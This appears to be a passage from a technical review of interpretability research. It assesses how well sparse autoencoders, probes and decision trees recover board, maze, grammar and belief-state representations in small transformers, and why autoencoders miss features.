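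A more basic limitation for board games is that surface latents can be perfectly stable. Othello's 60 square tokens are frequent and easy to tell apart, so latents for the latest move would probably recur in every run.

### Finding the connections in a maze

The maze study by Spies and colleagues tried several of these filters on the same latents. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried linear probes in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. They trained a transformer with about 1.2 million parameters, "hallway", on mazes without forks, and one with about 9.6 million, "jirpy", on mazes with forks. On 6×6 mazes with forks and no loops, jirpy produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of cases and hallway in 24.2%.

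Ivanitskiy and colleagues read the whole maze from a single activation, at the marker where the path begins. They trained a separate probe for each cell and each of four directions to predict whether there was a wall. The probes worked best on the second layer of the jirpy model, although the outer walls made some answers trivial. They found no clear linear map of the maze in the hallway model. Jirpy's map became easier to read at the same stage of training as its solutions improved, which they call suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the map. Spies and colleagues report that attempts to control the models with these probes had little success.

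#### Heads that gather the coordinates

Spies and colleagues started with the attention heads of two stronger models, Stan and Terry. The input describes each connection with four tokens: a coordinate, an arrow, a second coordinate and a semicolon. The two coordinates are three positions and one position before the semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to one or both of these positions, which brings the connection's two cells together in one activation.

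In Stan, one head mainly attends to "even" cells, whose coordinates add up to an even number, and another to "odd" cells. The third more often splits its attention between the two coordinates and sometimes attends to odd cells in place of the second head. Two neighbouring cells always have opposite parity, so every connection contains one even cell and one odd cell. After about position 100 in the input, Stan's heads instead attend five and seven positions back, to the coordinates of the previous connection.

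#### From the difference filter to decision trees

Spies and colleagues then trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after the first layer. On average, 20.9 latents were active in Terry and 28.4 in Stan, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions did not change the models' behaviour.

The first method for finding the latents for each connection was to compare mazes with and without it. This worked for some connections and failed for others. The relevant latents did not all change by the same amount, and other latents changed with them. For example, adding or removing a connection can alter the correct path, so latents related to the path also appeared in the difference.

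They therefore trained a decision tree for each possible connection. Each tree used the latent values at the semicolon after the connection to predict whether the connection was present, and had 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. This removes much of the noise in the difference filter, because a latent that changes in only some pairs is a poor predictor of the connection.

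In Terry, one latent was almost enough to identify each connection. In Stan, the trees used latent 1422 for every connection, plus a second latent specific to each one. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same kind of code, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one training run.

Spies and colleagues suggest that Stan does not fully separate the maze from positional information, which it learns as a vector for each place in the input. This might also explain why earlier edits failed. Editing along a linear probe's direction could change both the specific part and the shared part, while editing one latent can leave the shared part alone.

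#### Do the heads and the latents agree?

The heads offer a check on the trees because they do not depend on the SAE. Spies and colleagues calculated what the three heads in Stan should write for each connection:

$$v = \sum_{h}\sum_{c} a_c^h\, W_{OV}^h\, t_c$$

Here $t_c$ is the embedding of cell $c$, $a_c^h$ is the attention that head $h$ gives it, and $W_{OV}^h$ is the matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. They compared $v$ with the dictionary directions for the same connection. The agreement was excellent, but only after they subtracted 0.6 times the shared direction from the specific one. They chose 0.6 to maximise the agreement, so the match looks somewhat better than it would have without tuning. But tuning a single number could hardly produce a match across dozens of connections by itself.

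In a second test, which needed no such adjustment, they replaced one head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection, and measured how much the connection's latent changed. In Stan, each head mainly affected the latents for connections whose cells it attends to. In Terry, the heads also affected the latents, but did not clearly specialise in different connections. Terry's heads are therefore harder to interpret than Stan's, although its latents are simpler.

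#### Adding and removing connections

To test whether the models use these latents, Spies and colleagues changed one latent at every semicolon and checked whether the path changed as it should. They used 200 mazes per connection and counted only those the model had solved before the edit. They added a connection by setting its latent to the highest value seen in a small sample, and removed one by setting its latent to zero. In one example, switching on Terry's latent 250 added a connection between cells (1,2) and (1,3), and the model took the new route.

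Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible explanation is that a removed connection is still in the input, so later layers can read its coordinates from their original positions, much as OthelloGPT's later layers restore a disc after a single edit. Nothing in the input contradicts an added connection, because the input never states that two cells are not connected. Edits that used a fixed value of 10 mostly worked less well than edits that used values taken from the data.

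In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, even though the edit placed the specific latent at semicolons belonging to other connections. Every removal failed, but these failures are not evidence about the latents, because Stan already failed on the test mazes before the edit. Removing a connection on the path in a maze without loops leaves no route to the target, so the test needs a maze with one extra connection. This makes the input longer than any in Stan's training data, and Stan's learned position vectors did not generalize to that length. Terry's rotary embeddings handle longer inputs better.

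The successful additions in Stan are more interesting because the model would have failed if the extra connection had been written out as tokens. Adding the same connection through a latent sometimes worked, so some of Stan's ability to solve mazes extends to more connections than it could take as input.

### Latents that correlate with structure but do not control the output

The maze edits worked often enough to show that some of the selected latents affect the network's behavior. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found latents that matched the structure of a task at least as closely but had no visible effect. They trained two-layer, 128-dimensional transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and simple English sentences. More than 99% of the strings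 each model generated were valid.

The arithmetic language has a clear hidden state, the number of expressions still needed. This number starts at 1, a two-argument operator raises it to 2, and a digit then lowers it to 1 again. One latent was active when exactly one more expression was needed, with a correlation of 0.97. Other latents corresponded to adjectives, verbs or the number of open brackets, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.999.

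Menon and colleagues then fixed the counter latent at its highest observed value, at zero and at the negative of that highest value. If the model used the latent to decide when to stop, it should have produced too many or too few expressions. In all four examples they show, which needed between one and eight expressions, the model produced the right number at every setting. Fixing the adjective latent at ten different values also left the mix of words and the grammar almost unchanged.

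This shows that correlation alone is a poor way to identify causal latents, but not that the counter itself has no effect on the model. The edit changed only one latent, so the others may still have carried the correct count. This is more likely for English, where the part-of-speech latents came from SAEs with 128 active latents for a 128-dimensional activation. With that many active latents, training puts little pressure on an SAE to concentrate a property in one of them. Menon and colleagues conclude that most latents have no causal effect, which is a broader claim than their tests of a handful of latents can support.

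They proposed a remedy that rewards causal latents during training. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the latent values at two tokens in the same sequence, and let $g$ be the calculation from the latents to the model's output scores. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big),\; \lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\Big)$$

for a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Moving the latents part of the way from one token to the other should then move the output by the same proportion. With this loss, editing the latents for parts of speech changed the generated text in the expected direction, although the grammar deteriorated sharply once the change became large.

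The loss itself is biased towards properties that affect the output in a nearly linear way, because it is zero when $g$ is linear. Menon and colleagues found causal latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which can always be followed by the same kinds of word. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, so the model needs attention to work it out. They found nothing comparable in the cases most like a board or a maze, brackets and arithmetic, where the model has to keep count.

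### Readable rules for Othello latents

The trees in the maze study predict a property of the task from the latents. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, instead trains trees that use the state of the game to predict when a latent is active. The tree is then a readable description of the latent.

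The network is smaller than OthelloGPT, with six layers and 128 dimensions, and was trained on about 5.7 million random games on a 6×6 board. When a position has $k$ legal moves, 99.62% of the network's top $k$ predictions are legal. Zhang trained an SAE on the residual stream after each layer and a transcoder, which replaces an MLP with a sparse dictionary that does the same job. Each had 8,192 latents. The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no properties, including the state of each square, recent moves, flipped discs and the stage of the game.

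Some of the rules are simple. One latent is active until somebody plays on square 8. Another is active when the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. The table shows the percentage of analysed latents whose trees exceed each of two F1 thresholds.

| Layer | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 84.9 |
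| 2 | 28.2 | 61.1 | 16.7 | 75.7 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 63.8 | 10.4 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 63.5 | 4.9 | 48.7 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 4.1 | 57.6 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 43.3 | 1.8 | 70.8 |

Zhang emphasises the steep fall at the higher threshold and concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later layers hold complex representations. But at 0.90 the percentages do not decline steadily across layers. They also exclude latents with fewer than three active or fewer than three inactive examples. In the first transcoder layer, the 150 latents above 0.99 are 58% of the 258 analysed but only 28% of the 543 that were ever active.

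The F1 scores are probably too high for rare latents because Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive positions. A rule that is right on 99% of each kind has an F1 of 0.99 on such a sample. If the latent is active on only 1% of positions in real games, half of the rule's positive predictions would be wrong, and its F1 would be 0.66.

Zhang also tried random forests, which combine many trees, but reports that single trees were enough for about 70% of latents in both kinds of dictionary. For the SAEs, this is hard to reconcile with the table, whose underlying counts put only about half of all analysed latents above 0.90. Neither method worked for 13% of transcoder latents and 20% of SAE latents. Zhang attributes these failures to properties missing from the list of 700. They might also come from the training method, which trained the dictionaries to preserve the network's predictions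 rather than rebuild its activations. A latent could then be useful for prediction without matching anything in the original network.

A latent can have a readable rule and still encode a fact about the input rather than the board. Many of the clearest rules are of this kind, such as "nobody has played on square 8". Filtering by causal effect does not exclude these latents, because the network has to use its input to work out the board, and changing them can have large effects. In one of six edits, all on a single game, Zhang swapped the values of two first-layer latents, for "the latest move is 32" and "the latest move is 18". The probability of a move that was legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

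An edit to latents for a disc had a less complete effect. Zhang set nine transcoder latents in the fifth layer to zero, all related to an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, but the probability of the moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. Setting the latents to zero removes the opponent's disc without specifying whether the square is now empty or holds the player's own disc, so the network may have been left without a consistent board. The control edit changed only one unrelated latent, and changing nine would have been a fairer comparison.

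Zhang also removed the least active transcoder latents from each layer while keeping the share of legal top predictions at or above 99.5%, or at the layer's original level. The last layer still had 800 latents after this. Only two of them had a rule with an F1 above 0.99, and 494 had one above 0.90.

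## How much do sparse autoencoders recover, and why do they miss the rest?

Cao and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can recover a board from a network's activations, but the studies' results look very different. In Othello, Robert Huben and colleagues found only 9 of 180 board features in 2024, whereas Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the board with a score of 0.95 out of 1. In chess, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar found in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) that edits based on SAEs hardly changed a network's moves. Much of the difference comes from what each study measured. Linear probes did better than SAEs in all three.

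### Nine board features out of 180

Huben and colleagues trained their own copy of OthelloGPT and an SAE with 1,024 latents on its sixth layer. They looked for single latents that could detect "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on a given square with an AUROC above 0.9. They tested 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state, leaving out the four centre squares because even linear probes fell short of 0.9 there. Nine latents passed, all for empty squares, which are easy to detect because the moves show directly which squares are filled. The best latent for a disc's owner scored 0.86, on a corner square, where discs never flip.

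Both the network and the SAE were weak. The network had trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original. Linear probes on it misclassified 10% of board squares. The SAE had trained on only 100,000 games, used the same weights for its encoder and decoder, and had no decoder bias. With about 122 latents active at a time, it still left 17% of the variance unexplained. Using separate encoder and decoder weights and moving to earlier layers together raised the count from 9 to 33.

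A better network might not have helped much. Another group reported very similar results in a reply to Huben, though without a full write-up, after training SAEs of several sizes on the original OthelloGPT.

The test is strict enough to reject a latent that is nearly always right when active but misses half of the cases, even if a second latent detects the other half.

### Rebuilding the board without a latent for each square

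Karvonen and colleagues used the original OthelloGPT, dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents and far more training data. Their coverage score measures how well the best single latent matches each property. Their reconstruction score measures how well all the precise latents together predict the board. The table gives their best scores.

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
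|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The chess figures are somewhat uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives different values, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, on what appears to be the same test.

Coverage is the score to compare with Huben's count, since both measure whether each property has its own latent. By that measure, both studies found that most squares lack their own latent. Reconstruction can still be high because many latents respond to a configuration of pieces, such as Karvonen and colleagues' example of a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. When such a latent activates, both pieces are nearly always present, but it doesn't activate in positions that have only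 one of them.

In the earlier example, the dictionary has one latent for each combination of "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine". Coverage is 0.67, but reconstruction is 1 because the two latents that include a given fact together find every case of it. If each latent stands for a combination of three such facts, coverage falls to 0.40 and reconstruction stays at 1. The Othello coverage of 0.52 lies between these values, but many other mixtures of latents could produce the same average.

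Some properties are missing by either measure. Karvonen and colleagues also scored the chess SAEs on properties that matter for strategy. The figures below are F1 scores or averages of them.

| Property of the position | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE reconstruction | SAE reconstruction, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
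| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The perfect score for check is easy to achieve, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and the network only has to carry that sign forward. The high score for the queen also means little, because an SAE on an untrained network does almost as well. En passant is a real success, because it depends on the last move and the positions of neighbouring pawns, and an SAE on the untrained network doesn't recover it at all.

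SAEs most clearly miss the property "can give check". A linear probe detects it with an F1 of 0.93, so the activations contain the information, but the best SAE latent reaches only 0.54, hardly more than the 0.52 on an untrained network. Pins are weaker evidence against SAEs, because the linear probe also does poorly on them, and the network may not represent them linearly.

### Editing a chess board through an SAE

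Davis and colleagues trained a 12-layer chess transformer on 94 million games. It recommends a legal move 99.9% of the time. For each layer, they trained a Gated SAE with 12,288 latents, 16 times the width of the residual stream. They then trained linear probes to predict the piece on each square, some from the raw activations and others from the SAE latents.

The probes on raw activations classified up to 95% of squares correctly, and the probes on SAE latents up to 88%. A probe on the token and position embeddings, before the first layer, scored 78%, and the probes on SAE latents from the first five layers did no better.

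To test the edits, Davis and colleagues took the piece that the network most wanted to move and tried to erase it from the network's record of the board. They subtracted the probe's direction for that piece and square from the residual stream. If the edit works, the network should stop recommending moves by the missing piece and choose among the other legal moves. The score is the total probability that the network gives to tokens that are legal on the edited board $B$:

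$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v$$

Here $y_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and $G_B$ is the set of legal tokens.

Edits based on the linear probes scored 0.888 on average, and those based on SAEs scored about 0.41. The abstract presents these as success rates of 88% and 41%, which is misleading because the unedited network also scores 0.410. On average, about 40% of its probability already goes to moves by other pieces. The SAE-based edits were better than no edit by a statistically significant but negligible amount. The network scores 0.997 on real boards, so the linear probes closed about 81% of the gap between the unedited score and that level, while the SAE-based edits closed almost none of it. A random vector of the same length as the probe's barely changed the output, so the size of the edit does not explain the probes' success.

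Davis and colleagues attribute the failure to the SAE's training, which rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not latents that match pieces and squares. That may be right, but their method of building the edits could also be at fault. For one kind of edit, they trained a probe on the latents and passed its weights through the SAE's decoder to get a direction in the residual stream. If an ordinary probe reads the board along $w$, a probe on the latents can copy it by giving latent $i$ the weight $w \cdot d_i$, where $d_i$ is the latent's dictionary direction. The decoder turns these weights into

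$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, d_i,$$

which need not point along $w$. For example, take $w = (0, 1)$ and two dictionary directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The weights are 0 and 0.6, and the decoded direction is $(0.48, 0.36)$, which points more along the first axis than along $w$. Weights that read the board perfectly can therefore make a poor edit.

The other kind of edit used the difference between the average latent values with and without a given piece. Once decoded, this should be close to the difference between the average raw activations, because the SAEs' reconstructions have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals. Davis and colleagues did not test an edit with the raw averages, which would show whether the SAE or the averaging caused the failure. They also did not edit individual latents, which Spies and colleagues did with some success in their maze models.

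### The claim that SAEs disentangle better than probes

Du and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about OthelloGPT. They argue that SAEs give more robust and disentangled features than linear probes, and that the probes mainly find whatever helps classification. For the SAEs, they took the 50 best latents with an AUROC above 0.7 from each of ten training runs and counted how often each square appeared. The resulting maps showed corners and edges in the first layer and more of the centre in later ones. For the probes, they counted the MLP neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction for each square, which produced more scattered maps.

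One set of maps measures the accuracy of latents and the other measures the alignment of neurons with a probe, so a tidier map for the latents doesn't show that they separate the squares better than the neurons do. A precise latent that misses half of its cases would also pass an AUROC threshold of 0.7. The agreement across ten runs doesn't show that the same latents recur, because different latents can point to the same square. Disentangled features should allow a researcher to change one square without changing the others, but Du and colleagues did not test this.

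There is therefore little direct conflict among the four studies. SAEs keep much of the information about the board, seldom give a square its own latent, and have so far been worse than probes for editing a model's representation of a chess board. Du and colleagues' claim is about separation, which the two sides have not measured with the same score.

### Why the penalty favours combinations

An L1 penalty trains an SAE to keep the sum of its latent values small. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1, and both are active with a value of 1, so the activation is $a + b$. Two separate latents rebuild it exactly with values of 1 and 1, which sum to 2. A single latent with the direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ also rebuilds it exactly, with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. For $k$ such features, the sum is $k$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{k}$ with a joint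 latent.

The penalties that researchers use to avoid shrinkage make the joint latent look even better:

| Penalty | Two separate latents | One joint latent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of latent values (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Sum of values to the power 0.2 (end of p-annealing) | 2 | 1.07 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |

In practice, SAEs trained with p-annealing on the board-game models had better coverage than those trained with the L1 penalty, so the advantage in this table cannot be the only thing that affects which latents an SAE learns.

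A joint latent reduces the sparsity penalty only when both features are active, and the dictionary still needs latents for the positions where they occur apart. An Othello board has 2,016 pairs of squares and four ways to assign owners to each pair, which makes 8,064 pairs of discs. A dictionary of 8,192 latents could give each pair its own latent, but only 128 would be left for everything else. Training should therefore favour combinations that occur often. In Othello these include lines of discs with the same owner, because a move turns a whole line at once. Huben and colleagues found a latent that seemed to be active when all five squares from F2 to F6 were white. Five separate latents would incur a penalty of 5, compared with 2.24 for one joint latent.

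An SAE can therefore miss a feature that the network represents cleanly, because another dictionary is cheaper than the correct one.

### Splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary can also split one feature into several more specific latents, an effect called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B had one latent for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on, and counted a split whenever adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

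Splitting lowers coverage but does little harm if a researcher can find all the parts. For example, a chess dictionary might have one latent for a knight on f3 in the opening and another for the same knight in the endgame. "Can give check" seems harder, because a check can come from any piece and any direction, and few latents detect it with the 95% precision that the reconstruction score requires.

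Absorption leaves a gap that is harder to notice. It arises when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". The SAE can add the general feature's direction to the specific feature's latent and leave the general latent off whenever the specific one is active. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial activations made of four perpendicular features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them exactly. Then they changed one of the rarer features so that it occurred only together with the common one. The SAE learned one latent that was active when the common feature occurred without the rare one, and another whose direction was the sum of the two features. Chanin and colleagues also proved that this solution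 has a lower loss than the correct one. Unlike the combinations described earlier, it needs no additional latents.

After absorption, the latent for the common feature is active on 20% of inputs instead of 25%. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.89. A researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate it most strongly would not notice the inputs it misses.

The same thing happened in Gemma. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but stayed off for "short", where a latent specific to that word was active. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues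 removed the latent's component along the probe's direction, switching it off had little effect, which shows that this small component carried the first-letter information.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it. The measure used probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates.

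Board games contain many such implications, although Chanin and colleagues did not study board games. In Othello, a legal move to D3 implies that D3 is empty. An SAE could therefore learn a latent for "D3 is legal" that also contains the "empty" direction, and a latent for "D3 is empty" that stays off whenever D3 is legal. In chess, "the knight on f3 is pinned" implies "there is a knight on f3", so the latent for the knight could stay off when the knight is pinned, a case that would interest a chess player.

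### A wrong L0

Giving each feature its own latent hurts reconstruction most when the SAE can activate too few latents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this on data with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE from the correct dictionary but set its L0, the average number of active latents, to 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away from that dictionary. One feature tended to occur with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up part of its direction. When they reversed the correlation, the latents picked up the same part with a negative sign. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so better starting weights cannot solve the problem.

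This could account for some of the failure in chess. Davis and colleagues' SAEs had an average L0 of about 14. Their edits came within the first 35 tokens of a game, or about 17 moves counting both players, when most of the 32 pieces are usually still on the board. An SAE doesn't need an active latent for every piece, since its bias can store the usual starting arrangement, but 14 active latents leave little room for the pieces that have moved and everything else the network represents. Davis and colleagues doubt that information loss from sparsity is the main cause. But a low L0 can do damage without losing much information, by making latents mix pieces that tend to occur together.

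Huben's SAE had about 122 active latents, so low L0 cannot explain its result in the same way. An SAE with one latent for each square's current state would need 64 active latents, plus some for other information. Too little training and the tied weights are more likely causes.

L0 may also affect coverage and reconstruction differently. In the first-letter task, sparser SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and denser ones had the reverse. Reconstruction uses precise latents even if they miss many cases, so a low L0 should lower reconstruction scores less than coverage scores.

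### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Since several dictionaries can have nearly the same loss, the starting weights may determine which one the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

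Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

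Many of the latents with no match in another run had clear meanings, so a single run can miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

The dictionary may still contain the missing information. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data in which some known features lay in a low-dimensional subspace. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. The same could happen with the three states of an Othello square.

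Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. This method should help with features that only some runs find, but it would not help with those that every run misses. The features missing from Huben's SAEs seem to be of the second kind, since ten runs with different seeds kept finding latents for the same squares, mostly in the ring around the centre and in the corners.

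### What each encoder can separate

An SAE may miss a feature entirely if the feature's geometry doesn't match what the encoder assumes. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), ReLU and JumpReLU encoders assume that a flat boundary can separate activations that contain a feature from those that don't. TopK encoders assume that features differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions.

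The labels "black" and "white" in OthelloGPT are a simple example. A single ReLU latent cannot be active exactly when a square holds a black disc, for the same reason that a linear probe fails. Two latents could cover these cases, one for "mine on Black's turn" and the other for "theirs on White's turn".

TopK uses a fixed number of latents, which will be too many for a feature that needs one dimension or too few for a feature that needs several. All these encoders also assume that a concept is a direction and not, for instance, a point or a region, an assumption that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes explicit.

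The scale of the directions matters too. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies the linear map that turns a network's last activation into output scores. This map can stretch some directions far more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as an equal error along the second, so training concentrates on the first.

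One experiment used artificial activations, each the sum of two out of 16 known directions in eight dimensions. When the space was stretched after the directions were added, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the stretched data recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.50. Undoing the stretch before training raised this to 0.84. When the known directions already lay in the space of the output scores, the same correction lowered recovery from 0.84 to 0.48. No single way of scaling the data is therefore best, and a researcher who doesn't know the true features cannot be sure which one to use.

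A similar imbalance might explain why Huben's first nine latents all detected empty squares, though Xiao and Wilson did not study board games. If the "empty" directions account for much more of the variance than those that separate "mine" from "theirs", reconstructing the "empty" directions accurately reduces an SAE's error more. Measuring the variance along each probe direction would show whether this imbalance exists.

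### Are squares the wrong units?

OthelloGPT may not represent each square separately, though all these explanations assume that it does and that the SAE fails to recover those representations. The network only has to predict legal moves, and a latent for a line of discs may be closer to what it computes than a latent for a single square such as D4. If so, a low coverage score reflects the researcher's choice of properties, and the SAE may have found the right units.

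A strong version of this objection conflicts with the evidence from probes and edits. Linear probes recover the state of almost every square, and editing the activations along one square's direction changes the predicted moves as the rules require. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps a second linear copy of the board. A probe at layer 5 scored 99.4%. A new probe, trained after the two directions that separate each square's three states were removed, scored 33%, which is chance level according to the paper. That is suspiciously low, because close to half of all squares are empty over the course of a game, so a probe that always answered "empty" should score higher. Unless the test used equal numbers of each state, the second probe may not have been trained properly. The result suggests, but does not prove, that the board information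 lies mainly in the directions the probes find.

A weaker version is more plausible. The network could store squares in a form that probes can read without having a separate direction for each square and state. Lee and colleagues treat squares and colours as distinct concepts and can build accurate probe directions from shared parts. If the network uses such shared parts, nothing in SAE training would favour the particular directions on the researcher's list. The best units may also differ between layers. Huben found the most single-square latents in SAEs trained on the early and middle layers, although probes read the board more accurately in later layers. The last layers need information about which moves are legal more than about who owns each disc, so combinations of squares may dominate the activations there.

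The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty creates combinations | Train an SAE on artificial activations that store real Othello boards with one known direction per square and state | The SAE still learns combinations |
| Absorption | Collect positions where a property is true but its latent is off | They share a more specific property, and its latent is active |
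| L0 is wrong | Train SAEs from the start at several values of L0 | Latents for the missing squares appear at some values |
| The result depends on the seed | Pool latents from many runs | Different runs find different squares |
| The network uses combinations as units | Compare an edit to a combination with separate edits to its squares | Only the edit to the combination has the full effect |

The test with artificial activations is the most informative because we know the right answer and don't have to work out what the network uses. If the SAE recovers the single squares there but not in OthelloGPT, the difference must come from how OthelloGPT stores the board. Lee and colleagues have already encoded real boards with random vectors as a control for their probe, and an SAE could be trained on the same data.

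Some evidence already bears on the last test. Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once by adding a separate direction for each, and the network predicted the right moves with almost no errors. If later layers responded only to whole combinations of squares, these edits should have worked less well. The edits do not completely rule out combinations, since adding the directions for D4 and D5 also moves the activation along their sum. A researcher could settle this by checking whether the neurons that use the board state respond in proportion to each square's direction or only when the whole combination is present. Nanda's layer-5 neuron, which combines the states of three squares to detect a legal move, suggests that the network stores squares separately and combines them later to detect legal moves.

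## What if the structure is a continuous shape?

For a hidden Markov model, the state to recover is the belief state, which is a probability distribution over hidden states rather than a list of facts. Theory predicts which distributions can occur, and researchers have used linear regression to find the predicted patterns in the internal representations of small transformers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are less suited to this because they tend to spread one shape over many latents.

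### One belief update

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At every step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

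One matrix per token holds all of this. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting that token:

$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \times 0.85 & 0.05 \times 0.075 & 0.05 \times 0.075 \\ 0.05 \times 0.85 & 0.9 \times 0.075 & 0.05 \times 0.075 \\ 0.05 \times 0.85 & 0.05 \times 0.075 & 0.9 \times 0.075 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first entry, for example, comes to 0.765. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of three probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the belief after token $x$:

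$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, which is also the probability of the token.

Before any token arrives, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is A, the numerator is (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), whose entries add up to 1/3. Dividing by 1/3 gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

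| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows differ, so a predictor cannot simply count tokens.

### The pattern in the triangle

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the point's distance from the side opposite that corner gives the state's probability. The equivalent shape for any number of states is called a simplex.

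For some processes, an observer's beliefs occupy only a few points. The zero-one-random process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts without knowing the phase can hold only seven beliefs about it. If the first token is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, which is 1 only half the time. If the next token is also a 1, the first cannot have been the random bit, because a 0 always follows the random bit, so the observer knows the phase from then on.

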